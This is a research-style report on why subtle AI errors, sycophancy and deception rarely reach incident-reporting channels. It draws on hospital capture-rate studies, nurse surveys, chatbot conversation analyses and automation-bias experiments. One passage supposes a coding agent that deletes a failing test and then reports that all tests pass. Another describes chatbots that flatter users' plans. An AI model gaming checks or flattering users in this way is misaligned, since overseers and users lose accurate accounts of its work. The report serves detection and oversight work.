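# Near-Miss Reporting for Subtle AI Misbehavior

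## What is a near miss when the output looks fine?

Near-miss reporting means collecting accounts of events that could have hurt somebody but did not, in the hope of fixing the cause before somebody is hurt. Airlines, nuclear plants, chemical works and construction firms do it. Researchers have recently proposed doing the same for AI systems, mostly the chatbots and software agents, built on large language models, that now answer medical questions and write code. Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued in 2023 that AI developers should share near misses through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive scheme. The idea comes from aviation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

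A wrong drug dose shows why near-miss reporting is appealing and why it is difficult. OpenEvidence is an AI search tool for clinicians that almost two-thirds of US physicians use, by its maker's count. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), from the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, reports that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found it made dosing mistakes for a heart medication, and mentions a dangerously high dose. The researchers found these mistakes in a study, but a doctor could get a similar answer at work and write the prescription. The pharmacist might know the drug, find the number odd and phone the doctor. But a busy pharmacist might miss a dose that is high but not absurd, and the patient would go home with the pills. Perhaps the patient tolerates the dose or forgets half the tablets, so no harm follows and nobody learns that the answer was wrong.

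The AI output is identical in both versions. Only the first one can turn into a report.

### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe four stages on the way to an accident. A *hazard* is a condition or capability of the system that makes harm possible, such as the model's tendency to give that dose in the pharmacy story. A *situation* is a hazard exposed to an environment where it could do damage, such as the same model in the hands of working doctors. A *near miss* is an event in which the system's interaction with its environment could have caused harm but did not, generally because of circumstances beyond the system's control. In a *harm event*, the harm occurs. Wei and Heim call hazards and situations *issues*, and near misses and harm events *incidents*. Other definitions of "incident" vary, and some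 official ones, including the one in the EU's AI Act, cover only harm that has happened.

The number of near misses depends a good deal on the definition. The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *2025 AIMS Annual Data Report* defines a near miss as an error that somebody intercepted before it reached the patient. Of the 11,614 events that Ontario pharmacies reported in 2025, 7,849 reached a patient and 3,765, about a third, were near misses. But 83% of the errors that reached patients did no harm. If all of those could have done harm, they are also near misses under Wei and Heim's definition, and the share rises to nearly nine in ten.

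The narrower definition requires someone to catch the error. *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025) records a similar requirement in the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which defines a near miss as an event that was "successfully prevented". Wei and Heim's definition also includes cases where luck prevented the harm. It is the better definition for AI because it covers the patient who forgot half the tablets. But reports under it are much harder to collect, because people who avoid harm by luck usually don't know about the error, unlike people who intercept one.

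The AI Incident Database, a public catalog that accepts submissions from anyone, has the same problem. It counts "near harm" as an incident, but has a separate class of "issues" for harm or near harm that has "yet to occur or be detected". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) quotes this wording from the database's guidelines. The definition groups events that have not happened with events that happened without anyone noticing, although the two are very different.

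Even when harm occurs, the AI's role may go unnoticed. Suppose the patient takes every tablet and collapses. The cardiologist blames the heart disease, and nobody knows about the AI answer. Wei and Heim make the general point that detecting an incident and attributing it to an AI system are separate tasks.

### Why engineers want near misses, and the dispute over ratios

Safety engineers value near misses partly because they are much more common than disasters, which gives an organization more to study. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. Similarly, in the California State Board of Pharmacy's figures on medication errors, pharmacies reported 93.6% of events (9,031) as harmless to the patient. Safety engineers also believe that near misses and disasters have the same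 causes, so that fixing what caused a near miss will prevent some disasters.

Both ideas go back to Herbert W. Heinrich, who studied insurance claims for industrial accidents in the 1920s. Heinrich concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury, and drew the numbers as a triangle. If these proportions were constant, a factory could count its near misses, cut them by half and expect half as many deaths.

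The ratio of serious accidents to minor ones and near misses is not constant. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* (2008) refutes the idea with a thought experiment about Russian roulette. If a six-chamber revolver holds one live round and two blanks, then over many games the deaths, powder burns and escapes will settle into a ratio of 1 to 2 to 3. Removing one blank as a safety measure halves the powder burns, but the same number of players die. The researchers also found no stable ratio across 11 sets of results on medication errors. Similarly, in British road accident data from 1993 to 2003, the share of fatal accidents hardly changed, while the share of serious ones shrank each year and the share of minor ones grew.

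Heinrich's own numbers are also poorly documented. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports the safety writer Fred Manuele's objection that Heinrich revised the ratio in later editions of his book without explaining why.

Part of the safety triangle can still be defended. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), which draws on data from more than 25,000 establishments, separates the claim that a triangle exists from the claim that minor and severe events have similar causes. According to the researchers' own account in the trade magazine ISHN, the expected pattern appeared when they graded mining injuries by working days lost, but not when they used the mine regulator's severity categories. They left the question of whether the causes are similar for further research.

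For AI, this means nobody should estimate harm by multiplying a count of near misses by a constant. Wei and Heim mention an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events, but given the revolver example, that is best read as "much more often". The shared-cause claim seems stronger, at least for cases like the dose. The pharmacist who phones the doctor and the pharmacist who doesn't are handling output from the same model with the same defect, so the causes match more closely than they do in most factories. But the claim shouldn't be extended to every case. A thousand reports of wrong antacid advice may be useless for predicting how a model would respond to a request for help with a weapon.

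### Three kinds of output that are wrong and look right

Near-miss schemes in other industries rely on errors that somebody can see, such as the wrong box on the counter or two aircraft too close together. *Subtle misbehavior* is an output or action that is wrong, flattering or deceptive but looks acceptable to the person who receives it. When it does no immediate harm, it may have no witness, because nobody caught it and nobody was hurt. How serious this problem is depends on the kind of misbehavior, because different people are in a position to spot each kind.

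**Subtly wrong content** is the simplest kind. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* gives examples from tests on HIV drugs. When asked whether a patient can take rilpivirine with antacids, the chatbot Doubao gave an interval of two hours, but clinical guidelines require four. ChatGPT said ainovirine could be taken with meals or on an empty stomach, but the official instructions permit only an empty stomach. For a missed dose of Biktarvy, ChatGPT advised taking it as soon as possible but left out the relevant 18-hour window. All three answers are as fluent and plausible as correct ones would be.

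A pharmacist could catch all three, and so could a patient who read the leaflet, because the correct information is written down outside the conversation. But people mostly ask because they don't know the answer. Often there is no immediate harm either. *AI chatbots ‘insufficient’ source for meds info* (Paola, 2026) describes a study in which answers from Copilot and Gemini to clinical medicines questions were "typically suboptimal", though most carried a low risk of harming a patient. The low risk is good for patients, but it also means that very little happens afterwards to alert anyone to the problem.

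**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Suppose a user describes a plan to quit a job and open a restaurant, and the chatbot calls it bold and well thought out. The reply may contain no false statements. The problem shows only in comparison, because the chatbot would have pointed out the plan's flaws if the user had presented it as a brother-in-law's foolish idea. A developer or researcher who can run both versions of the question could detect this, and perhaps a friend who knows the restaurant trade could too. The user sees only the flattering reply and has less reason than anyone to complain about it.

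**Deception** here means model behavior that leads a person to a false belief, about the world or about what the model did, in a way that serves the model's task or reward. The definition applies whether or not the model is conscious. If the false belief is about the world, an informed reader can spot the false statement, just as they could spot a wrong dose. But they will report it as an error, because the text shows nothing more. Determining whether it was deception requires evidence of how the model produced the answer, such as the documents it had available or the reasoning it wrote.

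Outside knowledge helps less when the false belief is about work the AI did. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and then writes in its summary that all tests pass, the summary is literally true, and neither a programming textbook nor a careful reading of the summary will expose the deletion. To detect it, someone would need either the log of the agent's actions, which the developer or the company that deployed it usually holds, or the skill and patience to inspect the code.

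The three kinds overlap. A chatbot that confirms a user's mistaken belief about a drug is both sycophantic and wrong, and a pharmacist can catch the error without suspecting the sycophancy.

Automated monitoring has gaps, so companies still need reports from users. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. They add that developers and deployers may be unable to detect some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, and that finding these depends entirely on reports from the people affected. Mild flattery across millions of conversations seems to fit that description, but the users who would need to report it enjoy it and so may not.

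### The reporting chain

A failure has to survive four steps before it becomes a usable report. Somebody has to notice that something is odd. That person has to judge it a failure, rather than a misunderstanding or a matter of taste. They have to report it. And whoever receives the report has to recognize what it shows. The share of failures of a given kind that gets through all four is the channel's *capture rate*:

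P(captured) = P(noticed) × P(judged a failure, if noticed) × P(reported, if so judged) × P(recognized by the receiver, if reported)

Each probability applies only to the cases that survived the step before, so the multiplication is valid even though the steps influence one another.

This table compares an obvious error, a chatbot giving a dose in kilograms instead of milligrams, with a subtle one, the two-hour antacid interval. **All its numbers are invented** to show the arithmetic.

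| Step | Obvious error | Subtle error |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 95% | 5% |
| Judged a failure, if noticed | 90% | 50% |
| Reported, if so judged | 5% | 5% |
| Recognized by the receiver, if reported | 90% | 40% |
| **Captured** | **about 3.8%** | **0.05%** |
| Captured out of 10,000 failures | about 385 | 5 |

The second column starts at 5% because few users know the correct interval. Half of those who do notice assume that the guidance has changed or that they misremember it. The reporting step is the same in both columns, so the users are equally diligent. At the end, an employee who is not a pharmacist receives a message that reads "antacid advice seems off", with no conversation attached.

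In this example, the obvious error is about 77 times as likely to be captured as the subtle one. A company that judged how often failures occur by the reports it receives would conclude that subtle errors are rare, even though the two kinds are equally common here.

Making reporting easier helps capture obvious errors much more than subtle ones. If twice as many people reported, the company would capture about 385 more of the obvious errors but only five more of the subtle ones. Even if every user who judged an answer to be a failure reported it, and experts understood every report, the company would still capture only 2.5% of the subtle errors, because the rest are lost in the first two steps, before users decide whether to report.

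Models repeat themselves, so if one model gave the same wrong interval to 10,000 people, five clear reports could be enough to expose the defect. (Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether that would be one incident or 10,000.) Repetition helps only if the first probability is above zero. If no user ever sees the log that shows the deleted test, the agent can delete the test for 10,000 customers and the channel will receive no reports.

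## How much do hospital reporting systems miss, and why?

A capture rate is the number of failures reported divided by the number that actually happened. A reporting system supplies only the first number, so the second has to come from another source.

Hospitals can estimate how much their reporting systems miss by comparing them with patient records. Staff write down doses, blood tests and symptoms so that the next shift can treat the patient, whether or not anybody thinks something has gone wrong. Reviewers can later look for harm in those records and see whether the reporting system has the same events. Few other fields can check their reporting systems this way.

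### The trigger tool

Reading every page of every record takes too long, so reviewers look for clues first. A *trigger tool* is a method of record review that searches for clues to possible harm and sends the flagged records to an expert. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American patient-safety organization, developed a version for whole hospitals in 2003, the Global Trigger Tool. It works like this:

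1. The hospital draws a sample of closed records, from stays that have ended.
2. Two or three trained employees, usually nurses and pharmacists, go through the discharge summary, drug list, lab results, nursing notes and so on. They look for triggers, such as an order to stop a drug, an abnormal lab result or a dose of an antidote.
3. When they find a trigger, they read further to work out whether care harmed the patient, and how badly.
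4. A physician examines their findings and signs off on them.

Suppose a patient on strong painkillers becomes hard to wake, and a nurse gives an antidote. The patient recovers, and nobody files a report because the nurse dealt with the problem. Months later, a reviewer sees the antidote on the drug list, checks the record for the preceding few hours and finds the overdose, even if the nurse never thought of it as an error.

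Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater...*, compared three ways of finding harm in 795 patient records from three large American hospitals. Together the three methods found 393 harm events. Reviewers using the trigger tool found 354. The Patient Safety Indicators, a government method that screens discharge codes, found 35, and hospital staff had voluntarily reported four.

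So voluntary reporting missed 99% of the events. *Patient safety in primary care* (Kavanagh and Cormier, 2023) cites the study for a figure of 90%, but in the original that number covers voluntary reports and discharge codes together. Even in the category for deaths, staff had reported none of the eight events.

At one hospital, a local team also went through everything on file about each patient, to get a fuller count to check against. The trigger tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered harm there, and voluntary reporting identified none. (Voluntary reporting did score a perfect 100% for avoiding false alarms, as any system with no reports will.)

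Classen and colleagues chose these hospitals for their well-established safety programs, which had received outside recognition. But all the researchers had ties to the institute that developed the tool and paid for part of the study. They used a broad definition of harm and did not try to judge whether better care would have prevented it. Four reports is also a very small number, and a slightly different sample might have doubled it.

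### The Inspector General's two counts

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services has no tool to promote, and it has twice measured how much patient harm hospital reporting systems capture nationwide. Its first study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), covers a random sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65. Nurses searched the records with a modified trigger tool, and coders looked for diagnoses that patients did not have on arrival. The study also flagged patients who were back in hospital within 30 days. Physicians then read the 420 flagged cases and identified the harm.

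HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients discharged ten years later and published the results in July 2025 in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The table also draws on Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 780, discharged October 2008 | 770, discharged October 2018 |
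| Harm events in their records | 302 | 299 |
| Events the hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| What counted as capture | Incident reporting systems only | Incident reporting or any other surveillance |
| Captured | 14% (40) | 35% (94) |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | none | 16% |
| Investigated by the hospital | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Followed by changes | 5 | 11 |

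The 86% and 49% figures measure different things, because the later one counts harm as captured if hospitals found it by any method. Hospitals flagged 54% of the 94 captured events through record review and 40% through real-time monitoring, such as automated alerts for sepsis. The drop may mean that hospitals have become better at searching for harm while their staff report about as much as they ever did. Hospitals in both studies were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm.

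Hospitals often took no further action on the events they captured. Those that chose not to investigate told HHS OIG that the harm was not preventable or was a known risk of the treatment, or that they already knew the cause and had dealt with it. Hospitals told patients about roughly a third of the harm events, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*.

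The agency that runs Medicare requires hospitals to report certain infections, and many states require reports of the most serious events. In *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, a companion memo to the 2025 report, Maxwell (2025) found that 15 of the 94 captured events fell under these rules and that hospitals had reported five of them. Two of the events they did not report to their states had contributed to deaths. In one, a patient with dying intestinal tissue waited five days for surgery.

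The numbers are small, and HHS OIG counted an event as unreported if the hospital answered "don't know". Still, one explanation shows how a hospital can have an event on file and misread what it was. Staff did not report a *C. difficile* infection because they believed the patient had arrived with it. HHS OIG's physicians reviewed the same case and concluded that the infection had developed more than three days after admission.

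### Staff did not think it was harm

The 2012 figures can fill in part of the reporting chain. For every event that staff had not reported, HHS OIG asked hospital administrators whether they would expect staff to recognize it as reportable harm. For 62% of all events, they said no. That leaves about 38% that staff could have recognized, and staff reported a little over a third of those:

0.38 × 0.37 ≈ 0.14

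HHS OIG calculated that if staff had reported every event of the kinds they commonly report, reporting systems would have captured 38% of events instead of 14%, still missing 62%. The estimate is rough because it relies on administrators' explanations of what their colleagues did two years earlier, but the gap is large enough that even considerable error would not close it.

The administrators gave various reasons why staff would not have seen an event as reportable: nobody had made a perceptible mistake (12% of all events), the harm was an expected side effect (12%), the harm was slight or staff had corrected it (11%), or that kind of event happened often (8%).

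The 2025 answers, which TechTarget gives as shares of the missed events, are similar. Staff saw 46% as known complications and side effects rather than harm. They could not tell another 20% apart from the patient's underlying disease. For 16%, reporting was not standard practice at the hospital, and 4% happened after the patient went home. Only 8% were events the hospitals thought their systems should have captured. Capturing all of those would raise the capture rate from 35% to about 39%.

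Hospitals can't tell bad luck from bad care without counting cases. If a ward has twice as many bleeds as it should, each one still looks like an expected side effect to the person at the bedside. Staff do have some reason not to report them. A doctor who prescribes a blood thinner knows that some patients will bleed, so filing a report each time may seem pointless. HHS OIG also counts harm from medical care whether or not anyone could have prevented it, and Maxwell gives the preventable share of the 2018 harm as 43%, so on this view much of the missing half is bad luck. AI users may reason in the same way. They know that chatbots make things up, so they may put up with an invented reference rather than report it.

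Staff report what their hospital has taught them to notice. In the 2012 sample, they reported every patient fall, and hospitals often train staff specifically to report falls. They reported only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections, although catheters are a common cause of harm. A fall is a sudden, visible event, while an infection builds up over days and may have several causes. Some administrators worried that this imbalance would skew safety work toward falls and away from slower problems such as blood clots.

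This example doesn't separate the effect of training from that of visibility, so it can't show how much difference training alone would make. Visible events also go unreported. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a September 2025 study in which nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and hospitalization.

Still, vague instructions seem to be part of the problem. For the 2012 report, HHS OIG interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals. All 34 hospitals told staff to report any harm, but none kept a list of what that included. HHS OIG recommended that two federal health agencies write one. In 2025 it recommended that the same agencies agree on common definitions and a taxonomy of harm, and its tracker still lists that recommendation as open. AI users could be given a similar list of examples, including an assistant that says it did something it didn't do, though even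 in hospitals such a list is more a recommendation than a proven remedy.

### What stops people who did notice

Staff do not report some of the failures they recognize. For *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues surveyed operating-room nurses at one large hospital in Nanchong, China, between February and May 2026. They used the broad definition of a near miss, which includes harm avoided by luck. Of the 2,200 nurses in the analysis, 1,551 had seen at least one near miss in the past 12 months, but only 478 of these (30.8%) had formally reported one.

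The most common near miss was a discrepancy in the count of instruments, sponges or needles, which 47% of these nurses had seen. This is among the easiest near misses to notice because someone is already counting the items.

The 30.8% is a share of nurses, so a nurse who saw eight near misses and reported one counts as a reporter. Li and colleagues recorded the numbers only in bands, such as "2–5", and did not estimate the share of events that nurses reported. Taking the middle of each band suggests that nurses reported roughly one in five, but the bands are so wide that this is only a guess. A survey like this also cannot include near misses that no nurse noticed.

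When asked what prevented them from reporting, 63% of the nurses agreed that they feared blame, 57% that they lacked time, and 56% that they feared damaging working relationships. Only 36% found reporting easy, 36% thought errors got a fair, non-punitive response, and 23% said they received feedback after a report. Yet 65% believed that reporting near misses prevents future harm.

Li and colleagues found that a good opinion of the reporting system was the attitude most strongly associated with reporting. Each standard deviation increase in a nurse's rating of the system was associated with 2.19 times the odds of having reported. A similar increase in perceived barriers was associated with a one-third reduction in the odds. Feeling able to speak up in the operating room was not associated with reporting after adjustment for the other factors. Perhaps a nurse can tell a surgeon that a sponge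 is missing and still see no reason to fill in a form about it.

Causation could run the other way, because people who report get feedback and learn how the system works. To test this, the researchers left out the question on feedback, and the association held. This partly answers the objection, but a survey taken at one time can't establish the direction of causation.

Nurses who worked on seven or more operations a day were less likely to have seen a near miss than nurses who worked on one or two, although they had more chances to see one. Perhaps busy people notice less. But nurses under more time pressure saw slightly more near misses, and the statistical model explained very little of the variation, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

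Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2025) found the same barriers of fear of consequences, extra work and a lack of feedback in *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care*, which covers 15 studies from seven countries. They also found doubts about the reporting system, too little training and an unencouraging culture, and they identify the under-reporting of near misses as a gap. If a hospital removed all these barriers, staff would report more of the missing sponges, but few more of the infections they attribute to the patient's illness.

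### Why a high count can be good news

If staff report only a fraction of incidents, the number of reports depends heavily on how large that fraction is. A hospital with many reports might be dangerous, or its staff might be more willing to report incidents.

English hospitals send incident reports to a national database, and regulators have used the reporting rates to judge safety. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 5.9 million reports from 148 hospital trusts, the organizations that run England's public hospitals. For 2011, it compared each trust's number of reports per 100 admissions with other measures of its quality. Reporting rates had almost no correlation (−0.01) with death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were. Their correlation with patients' ratings of their care was 0.09 and not statistically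 significant.

The reporting rate correlated with how staff said their trust handled incidents. It was higher where staff said the trust encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26), told them about incidents (0.23) and gave feedback on the changes that followed (0.20). It was lower where staff said the trust punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). It was not significantly related to whether staff had seen an incident in the past month.

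These correlations are weak, and they can't show that encouragement causes reporting. Death rates and patient ratings are also crude measures of safety, so they could miss a real link between reporting and safety. But the database's growth also suggests that the number of reports depends on more than how dangerous hospitals are. It received 66,931 reports from these hospitals between 2003 and 2005, and more than a million in 2013 alone, an increase too large to be explained by English hospitals becoming more dangerous. Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to assess a hospital's safety, which means that a low rate isn't evidence that a hospital is safe.

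An AI company faces the same ambiguity. If it improves its reporting form and complaints double, its model may be no worse than before. A regulator or journalist who ranks companies by the number of complaints would penalize those that make it easier to report problems.

### Mistakes that looked reasonable at the time

Most of the harm in these studies left a physical trace. The closest medical parallel to a subtle AI error is a wrong diagnosis that made sense at the time. Suppose a patient with appendicitis comes in with stomach pain, and the doctor diagnoses a passing infection and sends the patient home. The notes will describe an infection, with symptoms that support it. There will be no antidote on the drug list and no abrupt order to stop treatment, so unless the patient comes back, the record will look like one of good care.

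Even trigger tools are weak at finding diagnostic errors. Classen and colleagues looked for physical injury from medical care and sorted what they found into types such as drug events, infections and falls, with no category for diagnosis. If the reporting system and the reviewers both miss a diagnostic error, it is left out of both the numerator and the denominator, and the capture rate looks higher than it is.

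Hospital staff do file some reports about diagnosis, but it is hard to tell what share of diagnostic errors these reports capture. *The impact of a standardized incident reporting system in the perioperative setting* (Heideveld-Chevalking, Calsbeek and colleagues, 2014) covers a Dutch university hospital where staff filed 27,008 reports in three years. About 15% of the reports were "diagnostics-related", but that label includes much more than wrong diagnoses. One example is an operation that went ahead without recent scans, a breach of procedure that a radiologist could see. The researchers had no record review to compare the reports with, so the 15% figure can't be used to estimate how many diagnostic errors went unreported.

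What gets reported also depends on who files the reports. Doctors make the diagnoses but filed only about 11% of the Dutch reports. Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in HHS OIG's 2012 sample. In the English data, doctors filed fewer reports than other staff but were about three times as likely to report a death. Doctors are best placed to recognize a doubtful diagnosis, but they seem to report mainly when a patient has been seriously harmed.

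None of this gives a capture rate for diagnostic errors. That rate is probably lower than the rate for harm in general, because a missed diagnosis looks like the disease getting worse. In the 2025 study, staff already struggled to distinguish a fifth of the missed events from the patient's illness.

Patients catch some of what staff miss. Kavanagh and Cormier, who argue for giving patients a larger role in safety, summarize several studies. In one, researchers interviewed 228 adult patients, of whom 8% had experienced a harm event and 4% a near miss. The medical record mentioned 55% of the harm events and 31% of the near misses, but the hospital's incident reporting system contained none of these events. In another study, 23% of 998 patients described at least one harm event after leaving hospital, but only 11% had one in their records.

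The first of these studies rests on perhaps 30 events, so its percentages could easily shift. Patients can also be wrong about the cause of what happened to them. In a survey of 2,582 patients, 29% described negative effects of their care, and physicians who reviewed these cases agreed that 71% were harm events, a respectable rate for untrained people. This result also suggests that record review, the standard for all the capture rates above, misses many events, especially near misses.

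In each of these studies researchers went to the patients and asked. They did not wait for patients to find a form.

### Where AI users differ from nurses

AI users resemble patients more than they resemble nurses. A nurse has learned what a normal dose and a normal recovery look like, and sees enough patients to notice when something seems wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot whether an antacid is safe with their HIV drug has only that conversation to judge the answer by.

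Reporting is also part of a nurse's job. The hospital pays for the time it takes, at least in principle, and Medicare requires hospitals to track and analyze harm. A chatbot user is a customer and can close the window without reporting anything.

Reporting also depends on staff seeing the outcome. A nurse is often still in the room when a patient bleeds or a sponge count comes up short. But administrators told HHS OIG in 2012 that when symptoms appeared only after discharge, reporting systems were unlikely to capture the event unless the patient came back and staff made the connection. Nearly all the effects of AI advice appear after the conversation ends. The user takes the medication or signs the lease days later and may never connect a bad result with the conversation.

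For AI errors that look fine, reporting rates will probably be lower than the hospital rates. But AI has two advantages. Reporting a chatbot doesn't get a colleague into trouble, so nurses' most common barrier to reporting mostly disappears, though it may return at work if reporting the error means admitting that you pasted it into a client's contract. AI conversations are also well suited to record review because they are saved word for word, while a medical record contains only what staff chose to write down.

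Professionals who use AI in their work fall somewhere between the nurse and the patient. A pharmacist, for example, is trained to spot a wrong dose from an AI tool and has a system for reporting medication errors. But if the pharmacist corrects the dose and carries on, as the nurse did with the antidote, the tool's developers won't hear about it.

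## Do users notice when an answer is subtly wrong?

Near-miss reporting depends on someone noticing the error, as a pharmacist does when correcting a dose. To find out how often AI users notice errors, researchers can read real conversations for signs that the user spotted a problem, which shows how people behave when nobody is testing them. They can also plant errors in an AI's output and count how many people catch them. Because they planted the errors, they know exactly what users should have caught.

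### Silence in 100,000 conversations

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access. They sorted the failed conversations by how the user reacted. In a *visible* failure, the user corrected the chatbot, complained or asked again. In an *invisible* failure, the user gave no overt sign that something had gone wrong. *Mixed* conversations contained both kinds.

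They counted 62,557 conversations, or 63%, as failures:

| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |

A company that searched these logs for complaints and corrections would find them in the visible and mixed conversations, which make up 21% of the failures.

AI models sorted the conversations in two stages. First, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) separately tagged each conversation with signals from a list of 63, such as a factual error by the chatbot or a correction by the user. Then Opus 4.6 read a short report of those tags, without the conversation itself, and decided whether there had been a failure and, if so, what type.

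Hiding the conversation from the judge made the verdicts more consistent. On a test sample of 10,000 conversations, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 86% of verdicts when they read the conversations and on 94% when they read only the tags. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.62 to 0.84.

The 0.84 agreement mostly measures how consistently the two judges turn tags into a verdict, because both read the same report. The models agreed much less on the tagging itself, which is the harder part, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.46 for false confidence. All these figures also compare models with other models, which could miss the same problems.

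Potts and Sudhof divide the invisible failures into eight types. The most common is the *walkaway*, in which the user leaves without getting what they came for. In the *silent mismatch*, the chatbot gives a plausible answer to the wrong question. A tenant who asks how to leave a lease early might get clear, correct instructions for giving notice at the end of one. In the *confidence trap*, the chatbot states something false with complete confidence and the user accepts it. A student who asks for a source might receive an article that doesn't exist, with page numbers, in a journal that does. (Both examples are invented.)

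Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where bad code often produces an error message and many users know enough to challenge a wrong answer. Silent mismatches were more typical of creative writing.

### Did the silent users notice anything?

Some of these users surely noticed. A user who sees that an answer is nonsense, closes the window and tries a search engine has noticed the failure and judged it correctly, but the conversation still counts as invisible. The 79% therefore includes people who dropped out at any of the first three steps of the reporting chain.

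In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user also sent only one message, so the transcript couldn't show an objection to the answer. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with more than one turn, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. That figure is fairer, but it still reflects only whether users objected, and some may have noticed an error without saying so.

The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. To see whether the results still held, Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 single-message prompts from the collection to four newer models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4). The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority of the remaining failures were again invisible.

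The follow-up is good evidence that models improved, but it can't show that users still miss the failures. No users read the new answers, so nobody could object to them and almost any failure would count as invisible. The improvement may also be overstated, because Opus 4.6 judged its own answers and those of comparable models. If it has learned something false, it may both write the error and approve it. Potts and Sudhof say the original analysis benefited from a judge much more capable than the models it was judging.

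Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, also asked whether skilled users react more. They had a model rate the user's skill with AI in each of about 27,000 WildChat conversations, which run to July 2025. The share of failures that were invisible fell from 85.6% among the least skilled users to 22.1% among the most skilled.

The comparison is partly circular. The model rated users as skilled if they refined requests and questioned the answers, and users who question answers will have more visible failures by definition. Skilled users also attempted harder tasks and had failures in 64% of their conversations, against 24% for the least skilled. About 41% of the skilled users' failures were invisible or mixed, so roughly 26% of all their conversations contained a problem they let pass. The same calculation gives 21% for the least skilled users. Skilled users object much more often,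 but they don't seem to let fewer failures pass.

### Planted errors

In experiments, researchers can measure whether people notice errors separately from whether they complain about them, because the researchers know where the errors are and have asked participants to get the answer right. Many of these experiments are about *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it.

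*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case but still passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%), but they readily spotted the defects that made the checks fail.

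In both experiments, more experienced people did better:

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Silent code defects fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 16.7% |
| Medium | 81.3% | 24.8% | 39.1% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 57.1% |

The coding study had only six beginners and seven advanced participants, so its figures for those groups are shaky. Still, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Experience with AI agents, as opposed to Python, made no measurable difference to how many defects people fixed.

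People who missed a defect usually didn't suspect it. In 34 of 43 missed cases, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company would therefore learn little by asking users how sure they are. It might learn more by asking how carefully they checked, because the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. Nobody has tested that question in a reporting channel.

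### Doctors, citations and lawyers

Chatbots have a similar effect on doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group got unaltered recommendations and averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The other group, for whom the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations, averaged 73.3%. Because the other three recommendations were sound, the errors probably lowered scores on the affected cases by more than the averages suggest. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse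 than none.

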